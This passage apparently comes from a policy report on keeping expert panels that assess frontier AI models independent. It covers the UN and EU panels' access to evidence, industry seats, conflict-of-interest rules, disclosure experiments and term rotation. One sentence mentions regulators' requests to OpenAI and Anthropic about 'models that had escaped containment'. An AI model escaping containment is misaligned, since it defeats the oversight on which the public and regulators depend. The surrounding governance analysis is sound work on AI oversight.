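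Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in all, have access to the information that reaches the panel, and only for a limited time. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would therefore rely on colleagues' accounts of evidence they had not seen, and the confidentiality rules may limit how much those colleagues can tell them. A lab or state that influenced the Commission's choice of those three could affect what the whole panel knew. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may have to rely on public evidence if none of them has been appointed rapporteur.

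The EU's arrangement is still much stronger than anything the UN panel has, because a lab that refused to answer the UN panel's questions would face no penalty. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it ignores a formal request or gives a misleading answer. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint members of the EU's scientific panel to do the work. For evidence that isn't secret, three members of that panel can ask the chair to seek a hearing with companies and other interested groups, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded.

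### A small pool of experts

Access is of little use without people who know what to ask for. Few people do, so the same names appear in several places. The European Commission's list of the EU panel's experts includes Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair; Markus Anderljung, Charnock's co-author on the paper about embedded assessments; Miles Brundage of the audit institute AVERI; Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research; and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR.

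METR has carried out pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. The EU panel could therefore judge METR's evidence with a member who has worked at METR, and send its conclusion to an office that METR assists.

None of this is improper, and a panel without such people would be worse at spotting a weak test. Under conflict-of-interest rules, members can step aside when the panel considers their own organisation's work. But this may remove the person who understands the test best, and it doesn't address a shared outlook among the remaining members.

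Kalkar and colleagues worry that independent evaluation is open to ideological as well as industry capture, because it relies on the goodwill of a few labs and lacks mature institutions. They would have lawmakers decide which risks need regulation and leave evaluators to check systems against those requirements. This would limit the influence of the evaluators' own priorities, but many judgements in a capability assessment are technical, and lawmakers cannot make them for the evaluators.

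Evidence is also weaker when evaluators think alike. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is only 0.8%. If they use the same method and have the same blind spot, the chance is close to 20%, and three reassuring reports would give a panel little more evidence than one. A shared outlook can also cause false alarms, since people who entered the field because they feared AI may all read an ambiguous score as a warning.

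Bringing in experts from elsewhere helps only if they can do more than contribute to other people's tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. They could not tell from this whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

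In the cases Adan and colleagues examined, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. The sample of documented projects is small, and most of the African ones did not concern dangerous capabilities. The finding still matters for a panel, because a member who doubts a result but cannot repeat the test can only ask the original evaluators to look again. The panel could give such members a computing budget and access to the model that the lab could not withdraw during the assessment. Otherwise, as Adan and colleagues warn, evaluators may avoid findings that could lead to them losing access.

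### Seats for industry and public-interest groups

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the labs, so a panel that excludes them loses expertise it can't easily replace. The EU's panel bars anyone who works for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, but industry can give its views through a separate advisory forum. The UN panel has no such bar, and four of its members work mainly for US technology companies.

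The best precedent for including industry comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments created a technical panel to advise them on how quickly they could give up each chemical, and the panel had committees for different uses. Many committee members worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. They knew which substitutes worked in practice, and they learned from one another.

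The committee on halons, the gases in many fire extinguishers, was one of the successes. Fire-safety experts had thought halons almost irreplaceable for some uses. The committee included people from the fire-protection industry and from large users such as armed forces. It found that testing, training and leaks released far more halon than fighting fires did, and that recycled stocks could meet many of the remaining needs. In 1992, governments brought forward the end of halon production in developed countries from 2000 to 1994.

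The arrangement caused more trouble with methyl bromide, a pesticide that growers used to sterilise soil before planting crops such as strawberries. Developed countries agreed to phase it out by 2005 but could request exemptions for critical uses. A technical committee advised on whether each applicant had a workable alternative. Environmental groups objected to members with ties to the methyl bromide business, while the United States objected when the committee recommended smaller exemptions than the country had requested. Governments allowed the United States to use more than a third as much methyl bromide in 2005 as it had used in 1991. Because governments made that decision themselves, the size of the exemption does not show that industry had captured the committee.

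In 2012, governments adopted new terms of reference for the technical panel and its committees, with a code of conduct and rules on disclosure and recusal, but did not exclude industry experts. They apparently thought the expertise was still worth the risk, although developed countries had largely completed the main phase-outs by then and less was at stake.

The two committees had different jobs. The halon experts had to work out how a whole industry could change, when controls were coming anyway and companies could profit from finding substitutes. The methyl bromide experts had to judge individual requests, each worth money to particular growers and suppliers. They also had to decide whether an alternative was economically feasible, which was open to dispute.

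A finding on one lab's model is more like a methyl bromide exemption, because the lab has no substitute to sell if its training stops and its competitors gain directly from the halt. The Montreal experience therefore supports using lab experts to design better tests or work out how governments could verify a halt. It gives much less support to letting them decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

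In 1991, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed another kind of protection, which they called tripartism. A public-interest group would join the negotiations between the regulator and the firm, with access to all the information the regulator had and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. A firm that wanted a corrupt deal would then have to win over the group as well. Because a firm might manage this, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the group's place and replace it if it became too friendly with the firm. Their case was mainly theoretical.

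An international AI panel would have trouble choosing which campaign groups to admit. Some care most about catastrophic risks, others about the harms of existing systems, and some may take money from labs or their founders. Labs would also object to sharing secrets with campaigners. A workable version might admit one or two non-voting observers for a fixed period, under the same confidentiality rules as the members. They could not block a finding, but they could state publicly that the panel had ignored evidence, without revealing what it was. A lab that wanted to keep such an omission quiet would then have to win over the observers as well as the members.

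In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while governments were still negotiating the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to combine independence with access to industry knowledge. They proposed a main committee of 15 to 20 experts. It would exclude current employees of industry or government and consultants who received significant pay from either, but former employees could serve. Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council that met at least three times a year and commented on drafts. The committee would also appoint working groups of 15 to 20 experts, each with at most three members who had ties to industry or civil society.

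Morse and colleagues would have the working groups work by consensus, so even one person could hold up a passage, though three could not outvote the rest of a group. They would reduce this power by having each group include all credible positions in its report, so members could print a disagreement instead of deleting the finding. However, a lab's expert might use the same rule to make a well-supported finding look contested, and the group would have to decide whether the objection was credible.

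The advisory councils pose less of this risk because their members would not write the report. Each council could add a footnote only if all its members agreed. To add one, a large lab would need the support of the smaller firms on the industry council, including some that might benefit from a halt at the frontier. The UN did not adopt this structure, but a panel that judged individual models could borrow from it. Lab experts could answer questions on the record and correct factual errors in a draft, then leave before the panel reached its conclusion. The panel could publish each non-confidential correction alongside its finding, so readers could see what the lab had asked it to change.

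## Conflict-of-interest rules

Lab experts who only answer a panel's questions can leave before it reaches a conclusion, but members have to stay and decide, and some of them have their own ties to labs, such as jobs, shares or research grants. Most expert bodies have rules about which ties members must declare, when members must step aside, and which ties bar a person from joining. The AI panels' rules are new, so the evidence on whether such rules work comes from drug regulation and from experiments with students.

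### Interests, opinions and misconduct

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could improperly affect an expert's judgement. A professor who owns shares in a lab has a conflict when judging its models, even if the professor judges them fairly. Outsiders can check who owns shares but cannot observe how ownership affects an expert's reasoning.

The IPCC (2024) defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. It distinguishes this from bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. An expert who sincerely believes that AI is harmless, and gains nothing if others agree, is biased but has no conflict. The IPCC deals with bias by putting people with different views on the same author team. This approach is less suited to financial interests, because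 two members with shares in competing labs would both have a reason to mislead the panel.

Misconduct is an act, such as taking a bribe, falsifying a result or hiding an interest. A member who declares a grant from a lab and votes honestly has a conflict of interest but has done nothing wrong, whereas concealing the grant would break the rules even if the grant never affected a vote.

Research careers make it hard to separate an interest from an opinion. A scientist who designed a test for dangerous abilities gains reputation, and perhaps funding, if a panel adopts the test. The IPCC's phrase "professional, financial or other" is broad enough to cover this, but few rules specify how to weigh an interest in reputation.

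Perceived conflicts matter too. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent. The EU's panel therefore counts as a conflict any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising. This standard is sensible but open to abuse, because a lab that expects an unfavourable finding could try to discredit a critic by complaining about a trivial tie.

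### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Disclosure, or declaring an interest, keeps the expert on the panel and lets colleagues and readers treat that person's views with more care. But the interest remains, and readers may not know how much to discount what the expert says. A declaration that nobody reads is useful only as evidence if something later goes wrong.

Recusal, in which a member steps aside from one matter, suits a decision about a single lab's model. It suits the UN panel's annual report much less, because the report covers the whole field and an employee of a frontier lab would have to miss much of the discussion. Recusal can also come too late if the member has already helped choose the tests.

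Recusals can help the lab under assessment. An alert from the EU's panel needs 31 votes regardless of how many of the 60 experts take part, so if ten recuse themselves, it needs 31 of the remaining 50, or 62%. A lab could give grants to the university departments of its most persistent critics, who might then have to recuse themselves because of money they never requested. Requiring a majority of only the members eligible to vote would remove most of this advantage.

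Exclusion keeps people with certain ties to interested parties off the panel. Nobody has to make a delicate judgement about a colleague during an assessment, and an interested party cannot weaken the rule case by case. However, the panel loses the excluded person's expertise. The rule also covers only the ties it names, so a ban on a company's employees does not exclude a consultant who owns its shares.

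### The UN panel's one paragraph

The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel covers conflicts of interest in a single paragraph. It requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest as part of their nomination, including financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members to keep doing so while they serve. The resolution sets no look-back period and no minimum value for shares, and it does not mention family members. It also does not provide for recusal or name anyone to judge the declarations. It bars employees of the UN system from serving, but not employees of any other organization. It allows two members with the same affiliation, so a single company could hold two seats.

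Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but they decide for themselves whether an interest is serious enough to count. A stricter rule would require them to list every relevant interest and let someone else decide which ones are conflicts.

According to Oweke, governments kept the resolution short because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest rules, but the AI panel has no plenary. The United Nations cites the disclosure requirement and the fact that members serve in a personal capacity when describing how the panel will stay independent.

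The UN may have done more in practice than the resolution required. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. But the panel's preliminary report contained no individual declarations, as Tucker and colleagues complained in July, so readers could not tell whether any member had agreed to recuse themselves from any part of it.

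### The EU panel's form

Applicants to the EU's panel had to fill in a much more detailed form. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required them to list jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, voting seats on scientific advisory boards and research support from the past five years. Support counted even if it went to the applicant's institution or was not in money. Applicants also had to declare:

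- current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's field, or 5% of the votes in it;
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect;
- expert testimony, and posts in which they had represented interests or defended an opinion on the panel's subject;
- relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents.

Commission officials read the forms, check them against public information and decide which interests amount to conflicts. They can reject an applicant, or appoint the person but exclude them from certain drafting, discussions or votes. The Commission publishes appointees' declarations but takes technical measures to keep them out of search results. The form has spaces for names, dates and descriptions but none specifically for amounts, so a reader may not be able to tell a small grant from a large one.

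The European Commission's bar on people who work for AI providers also covers anyone who has a contract with one. Under the call, the bar applies from the application to the end of the term. The implementing regulation limits it to relationships that "could affect" the expert's independence. Without that condition, the bar would cover anyone with a paid chatbot subscription. But the condition leaves the AI Office room to interpret the rule, and the office can dismiss a member who breaks it. If the office found an adviser troublesome, it could use the rule as a pretext to scrutinize that person's contracts.

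The form is less thorough about governments. It defines a "legal entity" as a business, or another organisation with significant commercial funding, and a "body" as a governmental, international or non-profit organisation. The question about past work covers employment with a legal entity, and unpaid posts with a legal entity or a body. Read literally, it includes an unpaid seat on a ministry's advisory committee but not a salaried job at the ministry. An applicant's CV would normally reveal the job, and a final question about anything else that could undermine independence might cover it. Still, the drafters were clearly thinking mainly of companies.

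The AI Act also requires the AI Office to actively manage and prevent conflicts of interest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). By late November 2026, the panel had contributed questions to the office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports. A member with a recent tie to either company could have influenced the questions that company had to answer.

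### The IPCC's confidential forms

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its first two decades. In 2010, after critics found errors in its 2007 report, the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed how the IPCC worked. Newspapers had also questioned the business ties of the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri. The accounting firm KPMG found that he had not profited personally from his outside roles, but the IPCC had no policy for judging whether the roles themselves were acceptable. The council recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy covering the IPCC's leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff.

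The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and the procedures for applying it in November. It also set up a committee of the 13 elected members of its executive committee and two legal experts (IPCC, 2016). The leaders of each working group review the authors' forms, and the new committee deals with the most senior posts, so the leaders largely judge one another.

The IPCC keeps experts' disclosure forms confidential. It destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends (*Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form*, 2024). Its conflict-of-interest policy applies only to current interests, so a consultancy that has ended and can no longer reasonably affect the expert does not count. Current jobs, investments and private-sector research support count if they are significant and relevant. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, and the policy has an unusual provision that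 authors should avoid approving, on behalf of a government, a text they helped to write.

| | UN panel | EU panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the interests | Not specified in the resolution | Commission officials | Elected leaders and two legal experts |
| What is public | No duty to publish | Appointed members' declarations | Forms are confidential |
| Period covered | Not specified | Five years for most ties | Current interests |
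| Shares | No threshold | Over €10,000 or 5% of votes | If significant and relevant |
| Research support | Not mentioned separately | Includes support in kind and to an institution | Private-sector support, if significant and relevant |
| Government posts | Not mentioned | Unpaid posts; paid ones unclear | Allowed, with limits on approving texts |
| Company employees | Allowed | Barred if the employer provides AI | Allowed |

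Experts may be more candid on confidential forms, particularly about their families, and a hostile government can't use the forms to find members with money troubles. But confidentiality works only if people trust whoever reads the forms. Tucker and colleagues point to the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and recommend itemised publication for the UN panel. Itemised publication seems right for a panel that might judge individual labs, because a journalist or rival lab will often know about a tie that an official has missed. The panel could publish the name of each organisation and a range for the amount, and keep details about relatives private unless they affected a decision.

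### Company employees on the UN panel

Oweke counts four members of the UN panel who work mainly for large US technology companies. This matches the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, which list senior posts at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The person at Salesforce is also a professor at Stanford. All four would have been ineligible for the EU's panel while they held those jobs. Two other members, a manager at the Russian bank Sberbank and a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, would probably have been ineligible too, because both firms supply AI models.

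Readers know who employs these members and can allow for it, but they do not know the size of each member's financial interest. Technology companies usually pay senior researchers partly in shares, and a job title does not reveal how many someone holds. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic, so a finding about either lab could affect the value of a member's shares in their employer.

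Four of the panel's 40 members cannot win a vote on their own, and a panel that summarises research on AI in hospitals or farming benefits from members who have built such systems. Their conflicts of interest pose a greater risk in the passages on frontier models and on the concentration of power in a few companies. The panel could keep the four out of drafting those passages and say so in its report. If the panel ever decided whether a particular model had crossed a halt threshold, their jobs should disqualify them.

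*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British news outlet Byline Times, alleges that the panel has ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN can acknowledge a conflict without admitting that it changed a finding. A working disclosure rule should identify some conflicts on an expert panel of 40, and finding none would be more suspicious. Readers need to know how the UN handled each conflict, and published declarations and recusals would let them check.

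### How financial ties relate to votes

Drug regulation offers the closest evidence on whether conflicts affect expert votes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether drugs are safe and effective. Their advice is not binding, but the agency usually follows it, and a vote can be worth billions of dollars to the drug's maker.

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, an American consumer group, studied 221 meetings of 16 such committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Overall, 28% of voting participants disclosed one, but only about 1% stepped aside. The researchers found a weak relationship between some types of conflict and how participants voted. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the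 margins less favourable to the drug at most meetings but would not have changed the result of any.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) uses more data and divides the ties into finer categories. It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members without ties. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. But the odds for members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ clearly from the odds for members without ties.

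A member who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way would vote for the company about 60% of the time with an exclusive tie and 83% of the time with an exclusive advisory role. The 83% figure is very uncertain because, judging by the statistical significance that Pham-Kanter reports, the true odds ratio for exclusive advisory roles could plausibly be anywhere from below 2 to about 15.

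These odds can be applied to the earlier example of a panel of 40 that would find a crossing by 24 votes to 16 unless a lab changed four votes. If ten typical members have an exclusive financial tie to the lab, and such ties work as they seem to at the FDA, the lab gains about one vote on average, which is not enough. If all ten have sat on the lab's advisory board instead, the average shift is 3.7 votes, which would put the finding in serious doubt even without bribery.

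Pham-Kanter's results do not prove that the ties caused the votes. Companies may choose advisers who already think well of their products, as happens when a lab supports researchers whose convictions suit it. The cause makes little practical difference to someone composing a panel, since members with exclusive ties are likely to be more favourable than others either way. It matters more for recusal, because if companies simply pick sympathisers, making experts give up their advisory roles before they join will not change how they vote.

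The finding about ties to competitors might suggest choosing experts who consult for every lab, which could work when the panel has to choose between labs. It would work badly for a halt across all frontier labs, because all of the expert's clients would lose.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on how people behave after declaring a conflict of interest. Students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other students who had examined it more closely. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimators' guesses were, and others according to how high the guesses were. Only some estimators knew how their adviser was paid.

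Advisers paid for accuracy suggested an average value of about $16.50. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their interest was hidden and $24 when the estimators knew about it. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed about $18, compared with about $17 for estimators who did not know, and they earned less.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel free to pursue their own interest once they have given a fair warning. A panel member who has declared a grant might similarly feel that the matter is closed.

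The three researchers found similar effects in later experiments, but other work suggests that the result depends heavily on the setting. When Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt (2010) repeated the task with advisers who could build a reputation over several rounds, the harmful effect of disclosure did not last. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish a bad adviser. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) found that disclosure neither helped nor hurt.

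Disclosure rules can also discourage conflicts of interest before anyone gives advice. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. A public disclosure form might similarly lead candidates for an AI panel to sell their shares or end a consultancy before applying. This benefit is easy to miss because the interests that candidates gave up never appear on the form.

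Disclosure should be safer on an AI panel than in the coin experiments, because panel members have professional reputations, serve for years, and have colleagues who can argue with them. But governments reading a capability assessment are in much the same position as the estimators, because they can't examine the model closely and don't know how much to discount a conflicted expert's view. It would therefore be a mistake to let members declare a serious interest and then take part as usual. The declaration should instead help a third person decide whether the member should step aside.

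### Computing credits

Many academics who study AI depend on labs for free use of models or computing power. Suppose a professor receives credits worth $50,000 a year from a lab and joins a panel assessing one of the lab's models. The EU form clearly covers these credits as non-monetary research support, even if they ended four years ago. The IPCC would count current credits if they were significant. Under the UN's rule, the professor must disclose them only if they might affect impartiality, and many professors would sincerely say they do not.

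The EU's ban on contracts might also apply, because researchers normally have to accept a lab's terms to get its credits. If the AI Office read the ban strictly, it would exclude much of the academic field. The regulation refers to relationships that could affect independence, which allows a more practical reading, but the Office would need to treat applicants in the same position alike.

A professor who receives computing credits from an AI lab is probably influenced more by the prospect of next year's credits than by those already spent. A panel could replace these credits by buying computing power for its members while they serve. It could also distinguish credits for a professor's own research from access provided solely to test a model, which an assessor can hardly do without. If the professor wanted to keep the research credits, it would be reasonable to recuse them from assessing that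 lab's models, and also its direct rivals' models when the assessment could lead to a halt.

### Shares left over from an old job

Someone who left a lab three years ago may still own shares in it worth millions. The EU panel's employment bar would not exclude this person, since the job is over, unless the share agreement counts as a contract. The person would declare the shares on the form, and the Commission would have to decide what to do about them. The IPCC's policy would also cover the shares as a current financial interest, and the UN panel's general duty to disclose applies to them.

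The earlier example valued a member's honesty at $2 million. A member with $20 million of shares would lose that much if a halt cut the lab's value by 10%. If that member alone could decide the finding, the lab might get the answer it wanted without offering anything. But if the member were one of 40 voters, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance of casting the deciding vote, the expected loss from voting honestly would be only $200,000. The same shares are therefore much more dangerous when held by a rapporteur, who controls the evidence and the draft, than when held by an ordinary voter.

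Selling the shares is the obvious remedy, but private labs often restrict sales. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the owner's investments without telling them what it holds, does not help if it cannot sell the one asset the owner put into it. A former employee who cannot sell could still advise on test methods, without voting on the lab's models or helping to draft findings about them.

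A panel also needs to ban its members from trading shares in AI companies from the start of an assessment until publication. Members may know weeks in advance that a finding will hurt a listed company, and could profit by selling its shares or buying those of a competitor. Insider-dealing laws cover some of this, but a ban would be simpler because those laws differ between countries and are hard to enforce against a panel whose members come from dozens of countries.

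### State employers and government grants

A scientist at a state-owned bank may have two conflicts of interest, because the bank may sell AI and the state may want its own labs to do well. Ukraine objected to the UN panel's Russian member partly on these grounds. The EU's bar would apply if the bank provided AI systems, regardless of who owned it. If the bank only bought them, the scientist would probably be eligible, and would not have to describe the government's interests on the form.

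The US National Academies consider the employer's position more explicitly. Their policy, quoted in *NAS on COI* (Pielke, 2010), says that an assessment of a person's conflicts must include the interests of the employer and business partners as well as those of a spouse and minor children. Under this rule, a panel would at least have to ask what the bank stood to gain. But the rule would still miss a professor at a public university whose government can easily end their career, and who may have less freedom than the banker but no financial interest to declare.

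Government money can also create more ordinary conflicts. Kahl uses public records about Yoshua Bengio, who sits on both the UN and EU panels, to ask who checks how an expert's roles interact. A UK AI Security Institute programme whose advisory board Bengio had joined awarded LawZero, the non-profit he founded, a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. The British government told the House of Lords that the board had no role in choosing grants and that the award covered LawZero's staff costs and overheads. It did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl describes these as questions for the institution, not allegations against Bengio, and notes that the government announced the project openly.

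A grant like this matters little when a panel reports on the whole field. It would matter more if the panel had to decide whether the British institute's tests of a model were good enough, because a member whose organisation depended partly on the institute's money would be judging the institute's work. Rules that cover only funding from companies would not address this conflict.

### A donor with shares in a lab

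An expert's most indirect tie to a lab is through philanthropy. For example, a foundation might fund the expert's research centre and also own shares in a lab. The expert would have no dealings with the lab and might not know about the investment. The EU's rules would require the expert to declare the grant if the foundation had an interest in the panel's field, but they do not require the expert to find out what the foundation owns.

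The Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the UN panel's donors, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. This is according to a disclosure by The Guardian, which had received support from the network for a series of articles. The disclosure, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative US outlet, did not give the size of the investment.

It is hard to predict how such a link would affect an expert. A foundation that holds a lab's shares might prefer lenient findings, but many people who invested early in AI also fund those who warn about it. The tie is also weaker than a salary, since to influence the expert the foundation would have to care about the shares, know what the expert was doing and be willing to use its grant as pressure. Disqualifying every expert with such a grant would be excessive. A panel could ask any funder that supplied more than, say, a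 fifth of a member's research budget to disclose its holdings in labs, and consider recusing the member if those holdings were large.

### Strict rules and a small pool

The standard objection to strict rules is that they leave nobody competent to appoint. The IPCC task group that drafted the policy similarly argued that the rules international organisations apply to their salaried staff were inappropriate for volunteer scientists and could discourage them from taking part (IPCC, 2011). In 2007 Congress made the FDA reduce the number of committee members who served with waivers from its conflict rules. Officials complained that suitable experts had become harder to find, and Congress removed the limit in 2012.

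The European Commission barred employees and contractors of AI providers from the EU's panel and still filled all 60 seats, including several with people who had led evaluations of frontier models. The UN had far more applicants than seats, so it could probably have replaced the four company employees on its panel without much loss of quality. A ban on current employment therefore seems workable. But a rule that excluded everyone who had ever worked at a lab, accepted its credits or belonged to a university with a lab grant would remove many of the people able to spot a weak test.

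Rules can avoid this by depending on each person's role. Tucker and colleagues recommend recusal and balanced author teams alongside disclosure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues favour tiered rules over a single rule for auditors' equity in labs. An AI panel could adapt this by barring anyone who drafts or votes on a finding about a lab from holding shares in that lab or its direct rivals. Members working on other subjects could keep modest holdings if they declared them. Outside specialists who answered technical questions would only have to disclose any holdings.

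The top tier would need an exception for diversified funds, since almost any pension owns a little of the largest technology companies. American ethics rules for federal officials have such an exception and also allow officials to own up to $15,000 of shares in a listed company affected by a particular case. A lower limit, or a ban on owning such shares, would be safer for a halt decision, and few experts need to own individual shares in the companies they judge.

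Sometimes the only person who understands a problem will still have a serious conflict. The IPCC's procedures allow it to keep such a person if their contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable, but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping them. An interested party could easily abuse this exception by presenting its preferred expert as irreplaceable. An AI assessment panel should therefore have to show that it looked for someone else, and people outside both the panel and the regulator it advises should decide whether the search was good enough.

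## Rotation and limits on terms

Conflict-of-interest rules cover ties that a member can declare, but other ties develop through the work. An assessor who tests one lab's models for years gets to know its staff, and a panel member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Limits on how long people serve and how long they assess the same lab can weaken these ties without anyone having to prove bias.

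People often use the word "rotation" for four different devices, each of which works against a different kind of influence.

| Device | Influence it should break | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assessors from one lab to another | Familiarity and repeated favours between an assessor and a lab | No rule, as the panel does not test models | No rule; the Commission assigns each task |
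| Limiting total service | The hold of a long-serving member over colleagues, and of an interested party over that member | No rule | None for members; two terms for the chair |
| Staggering terms | A temporary majority's chance to replace everyone at once | All 40 terms end together | All terms end together |
| Making terms non-renewable | An appointing body's hold over members who want to stay | Resolution does not say | Renewable without a stated limit |

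A body can limit terms, stagger them, or rotate assessors between labs without doing the other two. Forty members with non-renewable terms could all leave on the same day if their terms were not staggered, and an assessor assigned to a different lab every year could go on assessing labs for thirty years if there were no term limit.

### When every term ends together

The UN panel's members took their seats in February 2026 for three years, so all 40 terms end in February 2029. The EU panel's two-year terms began in June 2026 and will end together in 2028. Under the European Commission's regulation, a replacement serves only the rest of the departing member's term, so departures will not stagger the end dates. The Commission also sets the number of experts for each term, after consulting member states, so it could shrink the panel as well as change its members.

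Suppose a coalition of states controls appointments to a panel of 40 for one year, and members serve three-year terms. If all the terms end that year, the coalition can replace the whole panel. If a third of the terms end each year, it can replace only 13 or 14 members. If the coalition's year in control comes at random, staggering does not reduce the number of seats it can expect to fill, because a one-in-three chance of filling all 40 also averages between 13 and 14. But the date when the UN terms end is known in advance, so an interested party can save its favours and threats for that date.

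Control of one year's 13 appointments can still decide a close vote on a 40-member panel. If the panel would have found by 24 votes to 16 that a threshold had been crossed, but a third of each side left and a coalition filled every vacancy with an opponent of the finding, only 16 supporters would remain, five short of a majority. The finding would survive only if about 32 or 33 of the original members had supported it. Staggered terms give better protection against a coalition that wants a conclusion no current member would accept, because the coalition would need 21 loyalists and therefore control of appointments for two years running.

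The General Assembly could start staggering terms in 2029 by appointing some members for one year, some for two and the rest for three, then filling each vacancy for a full term. The initial terms should be assigned by lot so that nobody can use the short ones to remove a particular expert. Lots also determined which of the International Court of Justice's first judges would serve three, six or nine years.

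A timetable for terms does not protect members if governments can change the panel itself. The UN General Assembly will review the panel, and may decide its future, during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, well over a year before the members' terms end. The resolution does not guarantee that they could finish those terms. The Assembly could reduce the pressure on members by agreeing beforehand that any change to the membership would wait until 2029.

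### The hope of another term

An appointing body can influence members through its power to renew their terms, without offering or threatening anything. Members of the EU's panel know that the Commission will decide whether they stay, and that an alert about a dangerous model may embarrass its AI Office. Suppose 34 of the 60 experts privately favour an alert, which needs 31 votes. If four of them hold back for fear of losing their seats, the alert fails, and the Commission might never learn that it had influenced anyone.

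Renewal also gives the appointing body better information. When it first chooses an expert, it has to guess how that person will behave. Two years later, it knows which members asked awkward questions. It can then drop them and keep the rest, even if nobody has changed their behaviour to please it.

The Commission decides which members of the EU's panel get another term and which get paid tasks, so an expert who values the income or the prestige has two reasons to stay on good terms with it. The income is probably small, because experts receive fees only for work as a rapporteur or contributor on tasks the AI Office has requested, not for alerts they start themselves. Many would give up the seat before they would suppress a finding. The chair and vice-chair can hold their posts for only two terms, but a former chair can remain a member. There is no sign that the Commission has misused its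 power over renewals, but the first ones are not due until 2028.

The World Trade Organization shows what a government can do with the power to block reappointments. Members of its Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, served four-year terms that governments could renew once by consensus. In 2016, the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, arguing that rulings he had taken part in went beyond the body's proper role. The remaining members learned that they could lose their seats over a ruling, whether or not the complaint had merit. From 2017 the United States also blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals. Staggered terms made the decline more gradual but did not prevent it.

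Non-renewable terms prevent the appointing body from using reappointment to influence sitting members, but they also force out the best members and remove a reason to work hard. A compromise would be to let a different body decide on renewals, such as a committee drawn by lot from former members. Members could also stay until their successors arrive, so that a state can't leave seats empty by refusing to fill them.

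### Rotation in the laboratory

The economist Klaus Abbink ran an experiment to test whether rotating officials reduces bribery. It appeared as a working paper, *Staff Rotation* (1999), and then as a journal article, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). Participants, mostly students in Bonn, played firms and officials for 30 rounds. In each round, a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, which players exchanged for cash at the end, and the official received three times what the firm paid.

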